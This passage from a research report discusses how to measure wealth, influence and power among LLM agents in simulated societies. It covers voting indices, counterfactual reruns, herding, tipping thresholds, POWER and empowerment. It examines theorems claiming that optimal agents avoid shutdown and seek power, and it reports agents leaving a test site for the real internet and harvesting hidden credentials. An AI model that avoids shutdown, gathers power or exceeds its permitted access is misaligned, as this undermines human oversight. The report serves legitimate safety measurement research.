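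A rank correlation gives every agent equal weight, so it may still fail to detect a ruler. If one agent stayed the richest of 100 while the other 99 traded places at random, the correlation would be close to 0. To measure entrenched power, researchers should also record how long each agent stays at the top and how often members of the richest tenth are still there a fixed number of rounds later. For markets, Kim and colleagues compute shares over a sliding window of ten steps, and some models' shares in their simulation dropped almost to zero before recovering. They also define retention as the fraction of a user's next choices that go to a model after the user first tries it.

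Running the same society several times can also show whether the same agent would win each time. The song-chart experiment used eight separate populations for each model and level of influence. Each song's score was the average difference in its market share across all pairs of populations. Scores were close to zero when the models chose independently and much higher when they could see what was popular. In a study of agents, a low score would suggest that a role or a starting advantage determines who gets rich, while a high score would suggest that early accidents do.

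### How an index misleads

A correctly calculated index can still mislead if it omits some holdings. The direction of the error is often predictable.

| Problem | Effect on measured concentration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out debts | Too low if the poor owe the rich, too high if the rich owe the poor | If Hilltop's poorest agent owes the richest 10 credits, the Gini is 0.80 instead of 0.48 |
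| Dropping poor or dead agents | Gini too low, but top share and HHI too high, or unchanged if the dropped agents had nothing | Without its poorest agent, Hilltop has a Gini of 0.42, a top share of 62.5% and an HHI of 0.44 |
| Leaving out assets without a price | Too low if the rich own them, too high if everyone owns about the same | A mill worth 50 credits raises Hilltop's Gini to 0.64 if the richest agent owns it, while a house worth 10 for each agent lowers it to 0.24 |
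| Using one snapshot | Too high as a measure of lasting inequality if agents take turns, too low if the leader is still gaining | With full rotation, Hilltop's Gini is 0.48 in any week but 0 over five weeks |
| Counting allies separately | Too low | If one owner controls both of Riverside's rich agents, the HHI is 0.78 instead of 0.39 |

Including debts also causes problems, because net worth can then be negative. If Hilltop's poorest agent owes 20 credits to the richest, its net worth is −18 and the Gini is 1.12. An index above 1 is hard to interpret, and squaring a negative share makes no sense. In a world with lending, it is safer to report assets and debts separately, along with who owes whom.

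The town economy that Regmi and colleagues built shows how much wealth a Gini can leave out. Their Gini counts the money in agents' wallets and bank accounts but not the money held by businesses, even though some agents own businesses. When they increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose by a factor of 4.6, and the wealth held at businesses and other places rose from 9.8 million to 14.9 million rupees. Wages hardly changed, and the agents' Gini stayed at 0.67. Crediting each business's money to its owner would show whether a few agents had become much richer.

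## Measuring who influences the others' decisions

Influence is harder to measure than holdings because a log records what every agent owned, but not what the others would have done without a particular agent. Researchers often count something easier instead, such as the attention an agent receives or the work it contributes.

Attention is how often others read, answer or mention an agent, which is easy to count in a simulated town or on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Contribution is how much an agent produces, such as proposals, plans or code. Neither shows that the agent changed a decision. In the hypothetical town with a council, Ada's speeches may get many replies without changing a vote. Ben's many successful motions look like influence, but if another agent would have proposed the same ones a day later, Ben only made the council pass them a day earlier.

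### Rerunning the society without an agent

To measure Ben's influence on a vote, a researcher can save the state of the town before the debate and rerun it from there, with and without blocking his messages. Suppose the council approves a new road in nine of ten reruns when Ben's messages get through and in three of ten when they are blocked. Ben raised the chance of approval by about 60 percentage points. If the council still approves the road in nine of ten reruns when only Ada's messages are blocked, she had no measurable effect on that vote.

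Measuring influence by replaying a game with one agent's messages changed also requires replays in which nothing changes, because the model does not always give the same answer. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Werewolf, a game in which seven players with hidden roles talk and then vote to eliminate someone. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one speaker's messages reworded, for example in simpler or richer language, but with the same content. Replaying a day with no rewording changed 14.2% of the other players' votes. Simpler language added 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Without the control, simpler wording would have seemed to change about 16% of the votes.

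Over 4,335 replays, no effect of wording on votes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The speakers may still have influenced votes through their claims, which were the same in both versions of a message. To reduce noise, the researchers reused the model's stored responses up to the first reworded message, so the replays had identical histories until then. Others can copy this method.

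Removing earlier statements can have a much larger effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces which earlier statements in a discussion support a later one, then reruns the later speaker without them. The later statement appeared with an average probability of 95.8% in ordinary reruns, 96.0% in a sham control and 2.1% when its supporting statements were removed. The speakers clearly relied on what others had said, but the test measured the effect on their statements rather than their decisions.

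The result also depends on what the researcher removes. Deleting an agent changes what every later agent reads, so the test measures the effect of the agent's presence rather than of any one message, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out. To learn whether Ben's speech about the road mattered, the researcher should replace only that speech.

Removing an agent can stop the whole system from working. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested small teams of agents with fixed roles. In teams with a coordinator working on PlanCraft, a planning task based on Minecraft, deleting agents made a few indispensable roles look responsible for most of the team's success. Swapping each agent's base model instead spread the credit much more evenly. If the council can't vote without its chair, deleting the chair mostly measures the chair's role in the procedure. Replacing the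 chair with a simple program that only calls the votes is a better test of persuasion.

Rerunning a simulation without one of its agents takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use a language model to predict the outcome instead. Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with real reruns of PlanCraft and found that 30% to 52% were wrong, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. More capable models were not reliably more accurate.

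Lu and colleagues also found that removing one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as testing many combinations, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. But this method can miss agents that duplicate one another. If Ben and a friend make the same argument, silencing only one of them may change nothing, even though silencing both might defeat the motion. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tests for this redundancy by deleting messages from what the deciding agent reads. It counts influence as redundant if deleting a group of messages at least halves how often the agent gives the response under study, but deleting the strongest single message has only a limited effect.

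### Voting power

Redundancy is easiest to see in a vote, because we can work out every combination without running a model. Hilltop and Riverside, the two five-agent towns, each have 50 credits and a Gini of 0.48. Every credit now carries one vote, and a motion needs 26 votes to pass.

Suppose all five agents in Riverside (22, 22, 2, 2 and 2 credits) support a motion. If one of the rich agents drops out, the others still have 28 votes and the motion passes. It also passes if one of the poor agents drops out instead. Removing one agent at a time would therefore suggest that nobody in Riverside has any influence, although the motion would fail if both rich agents dropped out.

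The Banzhaf index avoids this problem because it covers every combination of votes. An agent is decisive in a combination if the motion passes with its support and fails without it. The agent's voting power is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers across all agents.

The other four agents can vote in 16 ways. In Hilltop (30, 8, 6, 4 and 2 credits), the richest agent is decisive in all 16, because the others have only 20 votes between them, so it has 100% of the voting power.

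In Riverside, a motion passes if both rich agents support it, or if one rich agent and at least two poor ones do. A rich agent is decisive in eight combinations:

- The other rich agent votes yes, along with none of the poor agents (one combination) or one of them (three).
- The other rich agent votes no, and two of the poor agents (three combinations) or all three (one) vote yes.

A poor agent is decisive only when exactly one rich agent and exactly one other poor agent vote yes, which can happen in four ways. The counts for the five agents add up to 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28, so each rich agent has 8/28 of the voting power, or 28.6%, and each poor agent has 4/28, or 14.3%.

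The table also shows what happens if a motion needs 70% of the votes, the threshold in Emergence World.

| Agent | Share of credits | Voting power, 26 votes needed | Voting power, 35 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop, 30 credits | 60% | 100% | 61.9% |
| Hilltop, 8 credits | 16% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Hilltop, 6 credits | 12% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Hilltop, 4 credits | 8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Hilltop, 2 credits | 4% | 0% | 4.8% |
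| Riverside, 22 credits (each of two) | 44% | 28.6% | 50% |
| Riverside, 2 credits (each of three) | 4% | 14.3% | 0% |

A supermajority rule can fail to protect weaker agents. The higher threshold gives Hilltop's poorer agents some power but takes all of it from Riverside's, because a motion in Riverside now needs the votes of both rich agents, and those votes are enough to pass it.

The index describes the voting rules and ignores how agents behave under them. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it misses alliances. If Riverside's rich agents always vote together, they win every vote even at the lower threshold. The index also misses persuasion. An agent with no credits has no voting power, but it has a great deal of influence if it persuades both rich agents to support a motion.

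Researchers can apply the same idea to conversations. Lu and colleagues give a general formula for an agent's effect, which in simplified notation is:

effect of agent *i* = Σ *w*(S) × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

Here S is a group of other agents, *v* is the outcome when only the listed agents take part, and *w* is the weight given to S. Removing one agent at a time puts all the weight on the group that contains everyone else. Giving every group equal weight produces the Banzhaf measure, before rescaling to percentages. With ten agents, the other nine can form 512 groups, and each group needs several reruns, so a researcher would test a random sample of the groups.

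### Do agent societies develop elites?

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured contribution on a much larger scale. It recorded over 1.5 million interactions in societies of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks.

The researchers turned each log into a graph in which every claim an agent makes is a point, with arrows from the earlier claims it uses. All the claims that descend from one starting claim form a cascade. In their example, claim 1 proposes a line of reasoning, claim 2 revises it and claim 3 contradicts it. Claim 4 revises claim 2, and claim 5 merges claims 2, 3 and 4 into the final answer. Agents can also delegate part of a task.

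Venkatesh and Cui measure concentration by the top share, here the fraction of a cascade's claims that come from its most productive agents. If all agents contributed equally, the top tenth would produce 10% of the claims. Venkatesh and Cui report that the top tenth's share exceeded this by up to 24 percentage points in large societies. One of their tables gives a smaller excess of 19 points for 512 agents, where the top tenth produced 29% of the claims. That share was 21% with 32 agents, so concentration rose with size whichever figure is right.

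They explain the rise by preferential attachment, which means that claims with many responses attract more. If claim *i* has already had *x* responses, the probability that an agent picks it next is:

P(*i*) = *x*ᵢ^β / Σ *x*ⱼ^β

If β is 0, every claim is equally likely to be picked. If β is 1, a claim with 100 responses is 100 times as likely to be picked as a claim with one. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, so the claim with 100 responses is only about twice as likely to be picked (100^0.16 ≈ 2.1). The effect at each step is weak, though it can add up over a long cascade.

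All the agents in a society shared the same base model, base prompt and tools, so the hierarchy must have come from their interaction rather than from differences in ability or persona. The shape of the network evidently mattered, since the top tenth of agents produced 17% of the claims when agents were linked in a chain and 32% when they were all linked to one another. The share was also 32% in a star, where one agent sits at the centre, so claims were just as concentrated when no agent had a privileged position.

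Chance also affects interactions and may explain much of the average share. About 19% of the agents in the GPT-4o-mini runs made no claims. If claims had been distributed at random and left that many agents with none, the top tenth would have made about 26% of the claims, and the Gini would have been about 0.42. The reported values for 512 agents are 29% and 0.39. The contrast between the networks is therefore better evidence of a real hierarchy than the average share is.

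Contribution share also doesn't measure influence. Suppose one agent wrote claims 1, 2 and 4 in the worked example, and two others wrote claims 3 and 5. The first agent produced 60% of the claims, but the author of claim 5 decided what went into the answer. The count of responses has a similar problem. It includes contradictions, so an agent can start a large cascade by being wrong. Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Some members of this "elite" may only have made the claims that the others argued about most.

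Venkatesh and Cui tested one intervention, which made agents merge their claims when too many branches had built up. It raised task success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and network, and reduced the top agents' share. This is causal evidence that merging affects both outcomes, but it doesn't show that any particular agent influenced the result. Testing that would require deleting an agent's claims, rerunning the society and measuring how often the final answer changes.

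### The influence of going first

An agent can also gain influence just by acting early. The Music Lab experiment of 2006 showed this in people, who chose among unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The song-chart experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* replicates the study with language models and newly generated songs. The agents acted one after another and never talked to each other. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

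The average Gini of the songs' market shares rose from 0.446 to 0.706 when agents saw the number of recommendations (the weak signal), and to 0.794 when the most recommended songs also came first in the list (the strong signal). The human markets started from a much lower Gini, so the increases are easier to compare than the levels.

| Population | Gini without social information | Increase with weak signal | Increase with strong signal |
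|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |

Inequality among songs rose less with reasoning models, and more with the other models, than it did with people. The comparison is rough because people heard the songs, while agents only read the lyrics. More capable models departed less from the choices they made independently, so these averages may overstate how much newer models would follow others' choices.

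These figures describe inequality among songs, not agents. To see which agents had influence, the researchers compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each market with those of the 690 who followed. With the strong signal, the average correlation between early and later choices was 0.88 for reasoning models and 0.93 for the others. The songs' popularity in the independent condition was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.34, respectively, with their market shares. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the later shares.

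People followed early choices less when the order of the list was not involved. With the weak signal, the first 30 participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.32 with later participants' choices, compared with 0.74 for the songs' independent popularity. Human choices also moved closer to independent popularity in the second half of 15 of the 16 markets. With the strong signal, the models' choices did not move closer to it on average, so an early lead was more likely to last.

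The independent condition is a real counterfactual because it removes only the social information, but it removes every agent's influence at once. To measure the influence of one early agent, a researcher could reverse its recommendations and rerun every agent that acted after it. If agents always act in the same order, this test might well show that the apparent leader is just the agent the scaffold calls first.

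### Authority in a village

In the village of 18 agents described earlier, authority went to those who made many proposals. Ji and colleagues also had a language model score how complex and informative each agent's speeches were. These scores did not predict authority, with coefficients of 0.05 when all agents had the same skills and −0.01 when the groups' skills were complementary. Authority remained unequal over the 30 rounds.

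When everyone had the same skills, only 6.9% of proposals went from one clan to the other, so an agent could lead its own clan without having much say in the village. A single ranking of all 18 agents would hide that.

The measure compares an agent's proposals with the work the recipients then chose. A close match counts as authority, even if the recipient would have made the same choice anyway. This is a serious weakness here because the division of labour soon became very stable. An agent that told its neighbours each round to carry on as before would have scored highly without changing what they did. Deleting a proposal from the recipient's prompt and asking for the decision again would show whether the proposal influenced the decision or only predicted it.

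Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with other base models and reported much the same pattern. However, several of their results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical to the last digit, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with two different models. Until someone explains this, it is safer to treat the result as a finding about DeepSeek-V3 only.

### What a committed minority can do

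Some experiments add influence deliberately and measure how much it takes to change a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) does this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, and both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few rounds. Once a population had agreed on one name, the researchers added agents programmed to use another name every time.

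The whole population switched to the committed agents' name once their number passed a critical threshold; otherwise, they remained a minority. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name was already in place. The 2% threshold was a single agent in a population of 48. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. An earlier, comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

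These are better tests of influence than counts of messages or proposals, since the researchers control which agents are committed and know what the population does without them. The committed agents own nothing, hold no office and can't argue for the name they promote. But they are scripted, so the experiment measures how easily the other agents can be influenced, not whether a language model would try to influence them. Most of the thresholds are also for runs limited to 30 rounds, and a smaller group might succeed with more time.

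The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but a follow-up with four other models also found large differences between conventions. The follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), calculated the thresholds for every pair of eight conventions. In populations running on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a committed group of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. A minority could overturn some conventions only in stages, through a third convention, although fewer than 10% of such indirect routes required less total commitment than the direct one.

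We therefore can't infer much about a group's influence from its success unless we know how readily the others would have accepted the alternative. A 3% minority that overturns a convention would fail completely if it tried to restore the old one. Researchers should have the same agents push in both directions. In a small society, they should also repeat the test many times, because Flint and colleagues found that the threshold there can vary considerably from run to run.

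## Measuring what an agent is able to bring about

Cora, the agent in the hypothetical town who can cancel any vote but never has, looks weak on most of the measures so far. She owns 5% of the credits, and rerunning a debate without her messages would change nothing. A Banzhaf index that included the veto would reflect her power, but it covers only votes, so it would leave out powers such as holding the only key to a bridge or having the right to expel a neighbour. To measure capacity, a researcher has to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently or wanted something different. The two main formal measures are POWER, which averages over the goals an agent might have, and empowerment, which measures how many different futures the agent can choose between.

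### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

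Here s is the current state and R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. V*(s, γ) is the total reward an agent would collect from s onwards if it pursued R perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the random reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

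Suppose Ada has a cart of flour that she can send to any of eight places, where it then stays. Each place gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and a perfect planner picks the highest. The highest of *k* such numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so Ada's POWER is 8/9. If a rival locks the bridge and leaves only two places within reach, her POWER falls to 2/3. An agent with no choice has a POWER of 1/2.

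Assuming that an agent plans perfectly can overstate its power. Turner and colleagues note that anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say everyone has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of the measure that replaces the perfect plan with the best one the agent knows how to find. This version is closer to what we can test with a language model.

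### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It doesn't involve goals. It treats the world as a communication channel, in which the agent's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. For one step, the formula is:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows, or as much of it as the agent can observe. The distribution p(a) gives the probability of each action. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum of I over all possible distributions p(a) is the channel capacity. With a longer horizon, A becomes a sequence of actions and S′ the state at the end of it. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, the agent doesn't have to follow the maximising distribution, because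 the measure concerns only what it could do.

If Ada picks each of the eight places with probability 1/8, the uncertainty about where the flour will end up is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing her choice removes all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. With the bridge locked, two places remain and her empowerment is 1 bit. Unreliable control lowers empowerment further. If the cart went to the wrong one of the two places 10% of the time, her empowerment would be 0.53 bits, and if it went wrong half the time, her empowerment would be zero.

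Cora has 1 bit on any evening when the council passes a motion, because Cora can either veto the motion or let it stand. This is true even if Cora never uses the veto.

Empowerment depends on the horizon and on what counts as the outcome. Suppose an agent appoints one of two treasurers on Monday and one of two budgets takes effect on Friday. In one town the treasurer determines the budget, while in another the agent can choose the budget separately. If Friday's state records only the budget, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over Monday's state and 1 bit over Friday's in both towns, although it controls more in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue for POWER, which is higher when an agent can make the two choices independently. They accept that empowerment could be adjusted, for example by measuring it over the whole sequence of states, which would give 1 bit in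 the first town and 2 in the second.

### Wallpaper and the treasury

Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about, regardless of whether anyone cares about them. An agent that can paper the council hall in any of eight colours has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that decides whether the treasury opens has 1 bit.

POWER also wrongly ranks the decorator above the treasurer, 0.89 to 0.67, if every state gets an independent random reward. The researcher can avoid this by choosing different goals. If the rewards depend only on whether the treasury opens, the treasurer still scores 0.67 and the decorator drops to 0.5. This flexibility is an advantage of POWER, but someone has to decide which goals matter and defend the choice.

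*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. A person has three moves and one of four possible goals. The first assistant makes a board of seven switches respond to the person but blocks all four goals. The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person's empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 bits with the second. This gap can grow without limit as the board gets bigger.

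The two approaches can disagree even without such a trap. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, a score based on goal attainment had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with empowerment.

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) ranks one position at least as high as another if it allows every future that the other allows. Measures such as POWER and empowerment never reverse this ranking, and they can conflict only when each position allows something that the other doesn't. For example, opening the bridge can't reduce Ada's capacity on any such measure. The decorator and the treasurer control different things, so their ranking depends on which measure we pick. A study that reports one agent as more powerful than another should therefore check whether the first agent's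 options include all of the second's.

### Estimating empowerment from text

In a world described in text, a researcher can't simply count states, because two differently worded sentences may describe the same one. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA to deal with this. It estimates a related quantity, effective empowerment:

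effective empowerment = E[I(a; s* | s)]

Here s is a state the agent visits, a is the action it takes there, and s* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. E is the average over the states the agent visits.

EELMA first turns each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a neural network to pick out the observation that actually came later in a run from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. The network does this once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. If including the action makes the real later observation much easier to identify, the action had a large effect on it. The estimate is the average difference between the network's scores with and without the action.

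Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games, a grid to move around and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the answer directly. Its estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. When a language model paraphrased the observations, simple counting was off by about 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13.

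They then tried two more realistic settings. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they compared four models. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on the GitLab, Reddit and shop-administration sites, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer service with software tools, the correlation was 0.71.

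The failures are more relevant to a study of power. One model scored high on the Reddit site partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the smallest models scored highest because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages that counted as control over the world. In a simulated town, an agent that keeps triggering new error messages could look powerful for the same reason.

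A test with a locked administration page comes closest to power as this report uses the term. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in, which gave it access to much more of the site. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The estimator had no prior information that logging in was important, so the method might help find moments when an agent gains new rights.

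### What effective empowerment leaves out

Empowerment takes the maximum over everything an agent could do, while effective empowerment uses the agent's actual behaviour. Cora's effective empowerment therefore depends on how often Cora uses the veto, even though the veto itself stays the same. If we look only at the next state, it is 1 bit if Cora cancels half of all motions at random, 0.47 bits if Cora cancels 10%, and 0 if Cora never cancels any.

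When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The grid and the permitted moves hadn't changed, so the agent's capacity was the same. The measure still suits their purpose, which is to evaluate how capable agents are without writing a test for every task. But we can't tell from a fall in effective empowerment whether an agent has lost a right or stopped using it.

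An agent that behaves predictably can also score zero. If it empties the treasury every time it gets the chance, its action is completely predictable from the state, so knowing the action adds no information about the future. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents many different goals, which makes their actions vary. Most simulated towns give each agent one persona and let it pursue its own aims, so the method could easily miss a single-minded agent that is taking over.

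Agents can score high without getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a control panel that gives people what they are trying to get 90% of the time. If its two outputs are swapped, people never get it, but an observer could learn 0.9 bits about a person's goal from the outcome both before and after the swap.

### Capacity depends on the other agents

In a shared world, we have to specify what the other agents will do before we can say what one agent could bring about. Suppose Ben opens or shuts the gate on a bridge and sets one of two tax rates. He can produce four combinations, or 2 bits, whatever Ada does. Ada's cart can reach eight places when the gate is open, which gives her 3 bits. Six of those places are across the bridge, and if the gate is shut, a cart sent across returns home, which is one of the two places on the near side. Ada can then reach only those two places,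 which gives her 1 bit.

| What Ben does with the gate | Ada's empowerment | Ben's empowerment | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves it open | 3 bits | 2 bits | Ada |
| Always keeps it shut | 1 bit | 2 bits | Ben |
| Opens it on half of days, and Ada knows before she leaves | 2 bits on average | 2 bits | Equal |
| Opens it on half of days, and Ada finds out at the bridge | 1.8 bits | 2 bits | Ben |

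Ada's cart and rights are the same in every row. The last two rows differ only in what she knows.

SovSim, the game with bosses and kings, is small enough for an exact calculation of this kind. Suppose capacity means control over the size of the next round's pool. If the three peasants leave 75 dollars, a boss can produce six different pools (2.6 bits) and a king can produce 18 (4.2 bits). Many choices have the same result, because anything from 60 dollars up grows to 120 and anything below 12 is lost. If the peasants leave only 39 dollars, about what the o4-mini peasants left, the boss and the king can each produce 11 different pools (3.5 bits), so the king's right to take without limit adds no capacity.

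In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) found a physical version of the same effect. They linked two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each act to increase its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When the right-hand pendulum instead acted to increase the left one's empowerment, the left one could stand upright at strengths where it had failed before.

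Replaying the other agents' actions from the log takes the least computation, but it becomes unrealistic as soon as the agent does something the others would have reacted to. It is better to predict their behaviour, either by rerunning the town with the real agents responding or, like Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, by averaging over a known policy. Shah and colleagues instead solve for an equilibrium, where no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own behaviour.

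The remaining option is to vary the others' behaviour and report the range of results, including the worst case. Oberman defines a person's power in relation to an AI adviser as what the person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) combines several assumptions in a metric of people's power. The metric uses worst-case behaviour by an AI to predict what a person will attempt, and the AI's actual policy to predict whether the attempt works.

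What we should assume about Ben's behaviour depends on the question. We should use his likely behaviour to forecast what Ada will achieve next week. We should use the worst case to find out whether he dominates her, since he could shut the gate at any time even if he never has. If we count Cora's unused veto as power, we have to count Ben's ability to shut the gate as power too.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

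POWER comes from a paper that also contains theorems about which actions are optimal. These theorems are too narrow to prove that advanced AI will seek power, although they are sometimes taken as proof of it.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room from which it can reach two other end states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in four. Turner and colleagues generalise this result. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, swapping rewards can turn any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Under certain conditions on the environment, keeping options open is therefore optimal for at least as many of these rearranged reward functions as giving them up. It follows that most reward functions favour avoiding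 shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over the long run.

The theorems cover perfect planners in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that they don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They give an example where one route leads to more POWER than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for most goals.

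Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the fears people base on them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power may be useful to an agent that is unwilling to disempower anyone to get it. He adds that POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales could seek it too.

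His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so it would be easy to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to what agents will do about ordinary shutdown. As with the wallpaper problem, counting only the differences that matter to the agent would require knowing its goals first, and the theorems are supposed to work without that knowledge.

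Thorstad's last objection seems the most important for language models. We learn little about what an agent wants by rearranging its rewards, because training doesn't assign values at random. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

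Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's quiz answers and its play as king in SovSim suggests that this refusal is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would act.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the existing theorems depend on quite specific assumptions about goals and situations, but notes that critics such as Thorstad have shown that the claim that agents will pursue power by default lacks support, not that it is false. He then proves, in a more general setting, that power is useful for most possible goals. However, we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and in those cases the result predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good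 chance of near-absolute power, since an option that leaves every outcome open is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants.

Oberman avoids the dispute over random rewards by using a definition of power that doesn't need them. Capacity can therefore still be measured, but the measurement doesn't show what an agent will want to do with its options. For someone running a simulated town, the theorems are a good reason to look for power-seeking, especially where one agent could gain control of everything. Finding out whether a particular agent seeks power still requires watching its behaviour.

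### What is practical in a simulated town

Exact calculation works in small games with known rules, such as SovSim, but is infeasible in a simulated town with many possible actions. *Emergence World* offers agents more than 120 tools, so ten turns allow about 6 × 10²⁰ sequences of tools, not counting the choices of what to write or whom to address. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that channel capacity is notoriously demanding to compute even in simpler worlds and usually has to be approximated.

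EELMA is much cheaper. Training it added about 5% to the cost of collecting the WebArena runs. But Song and colleagues used at least 800 runs for each of their text games, and few people can afford that many runs of a whole town. They also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is a large part of power in a town with a council.

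The easiest substitute is a table of rights, which takes an afternoon and no computing. The researcher reads the scaffold's code and lists what each agent can do that others can't, who can stop the agent from doing it, and whether the agent can give the right away. The table would include Cora's veto and Ben's gate, but not titles in persona prompts.

For a single important decision, a researcher can also count reachable outcomes. The researcher saves the town's state just before the decision, forces each permitted action in turn and records how many clearly different situations exist a day later. The base-2 logarithm of that number is a rough estimate of empowerment, provided that rerunning the same action leads to the same situation. Otherwise, the count includes random differences that the agent doesn't control. Grouping outcomes by things that matter, such as who holds office or whether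 the treasury is empty, keeps trivial differences out of the count.

The best practical substitute is to test agents on a set of goals, which follows the version of POWER for imperfect planners. The researcher picks perhaps eight goals that matter in the town, such as raising the tax, blocking a law or getting a rival expelled. Starting each run from the same saved state, the researcher instructs one agent to pursue one goal and lets the town run for a few days. With ten agents and five reruns per agent for each goal, this takes 400 short reruns.

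The battery needs control runs in which nobody receives the goal, just as the reruns that measure influence need a control. An agent's capacity to achieve a goal is how much more often the goal is achieved when the agent is trying than in the control runs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar comparison with chance to monitor how much power people retain in a deployed system.

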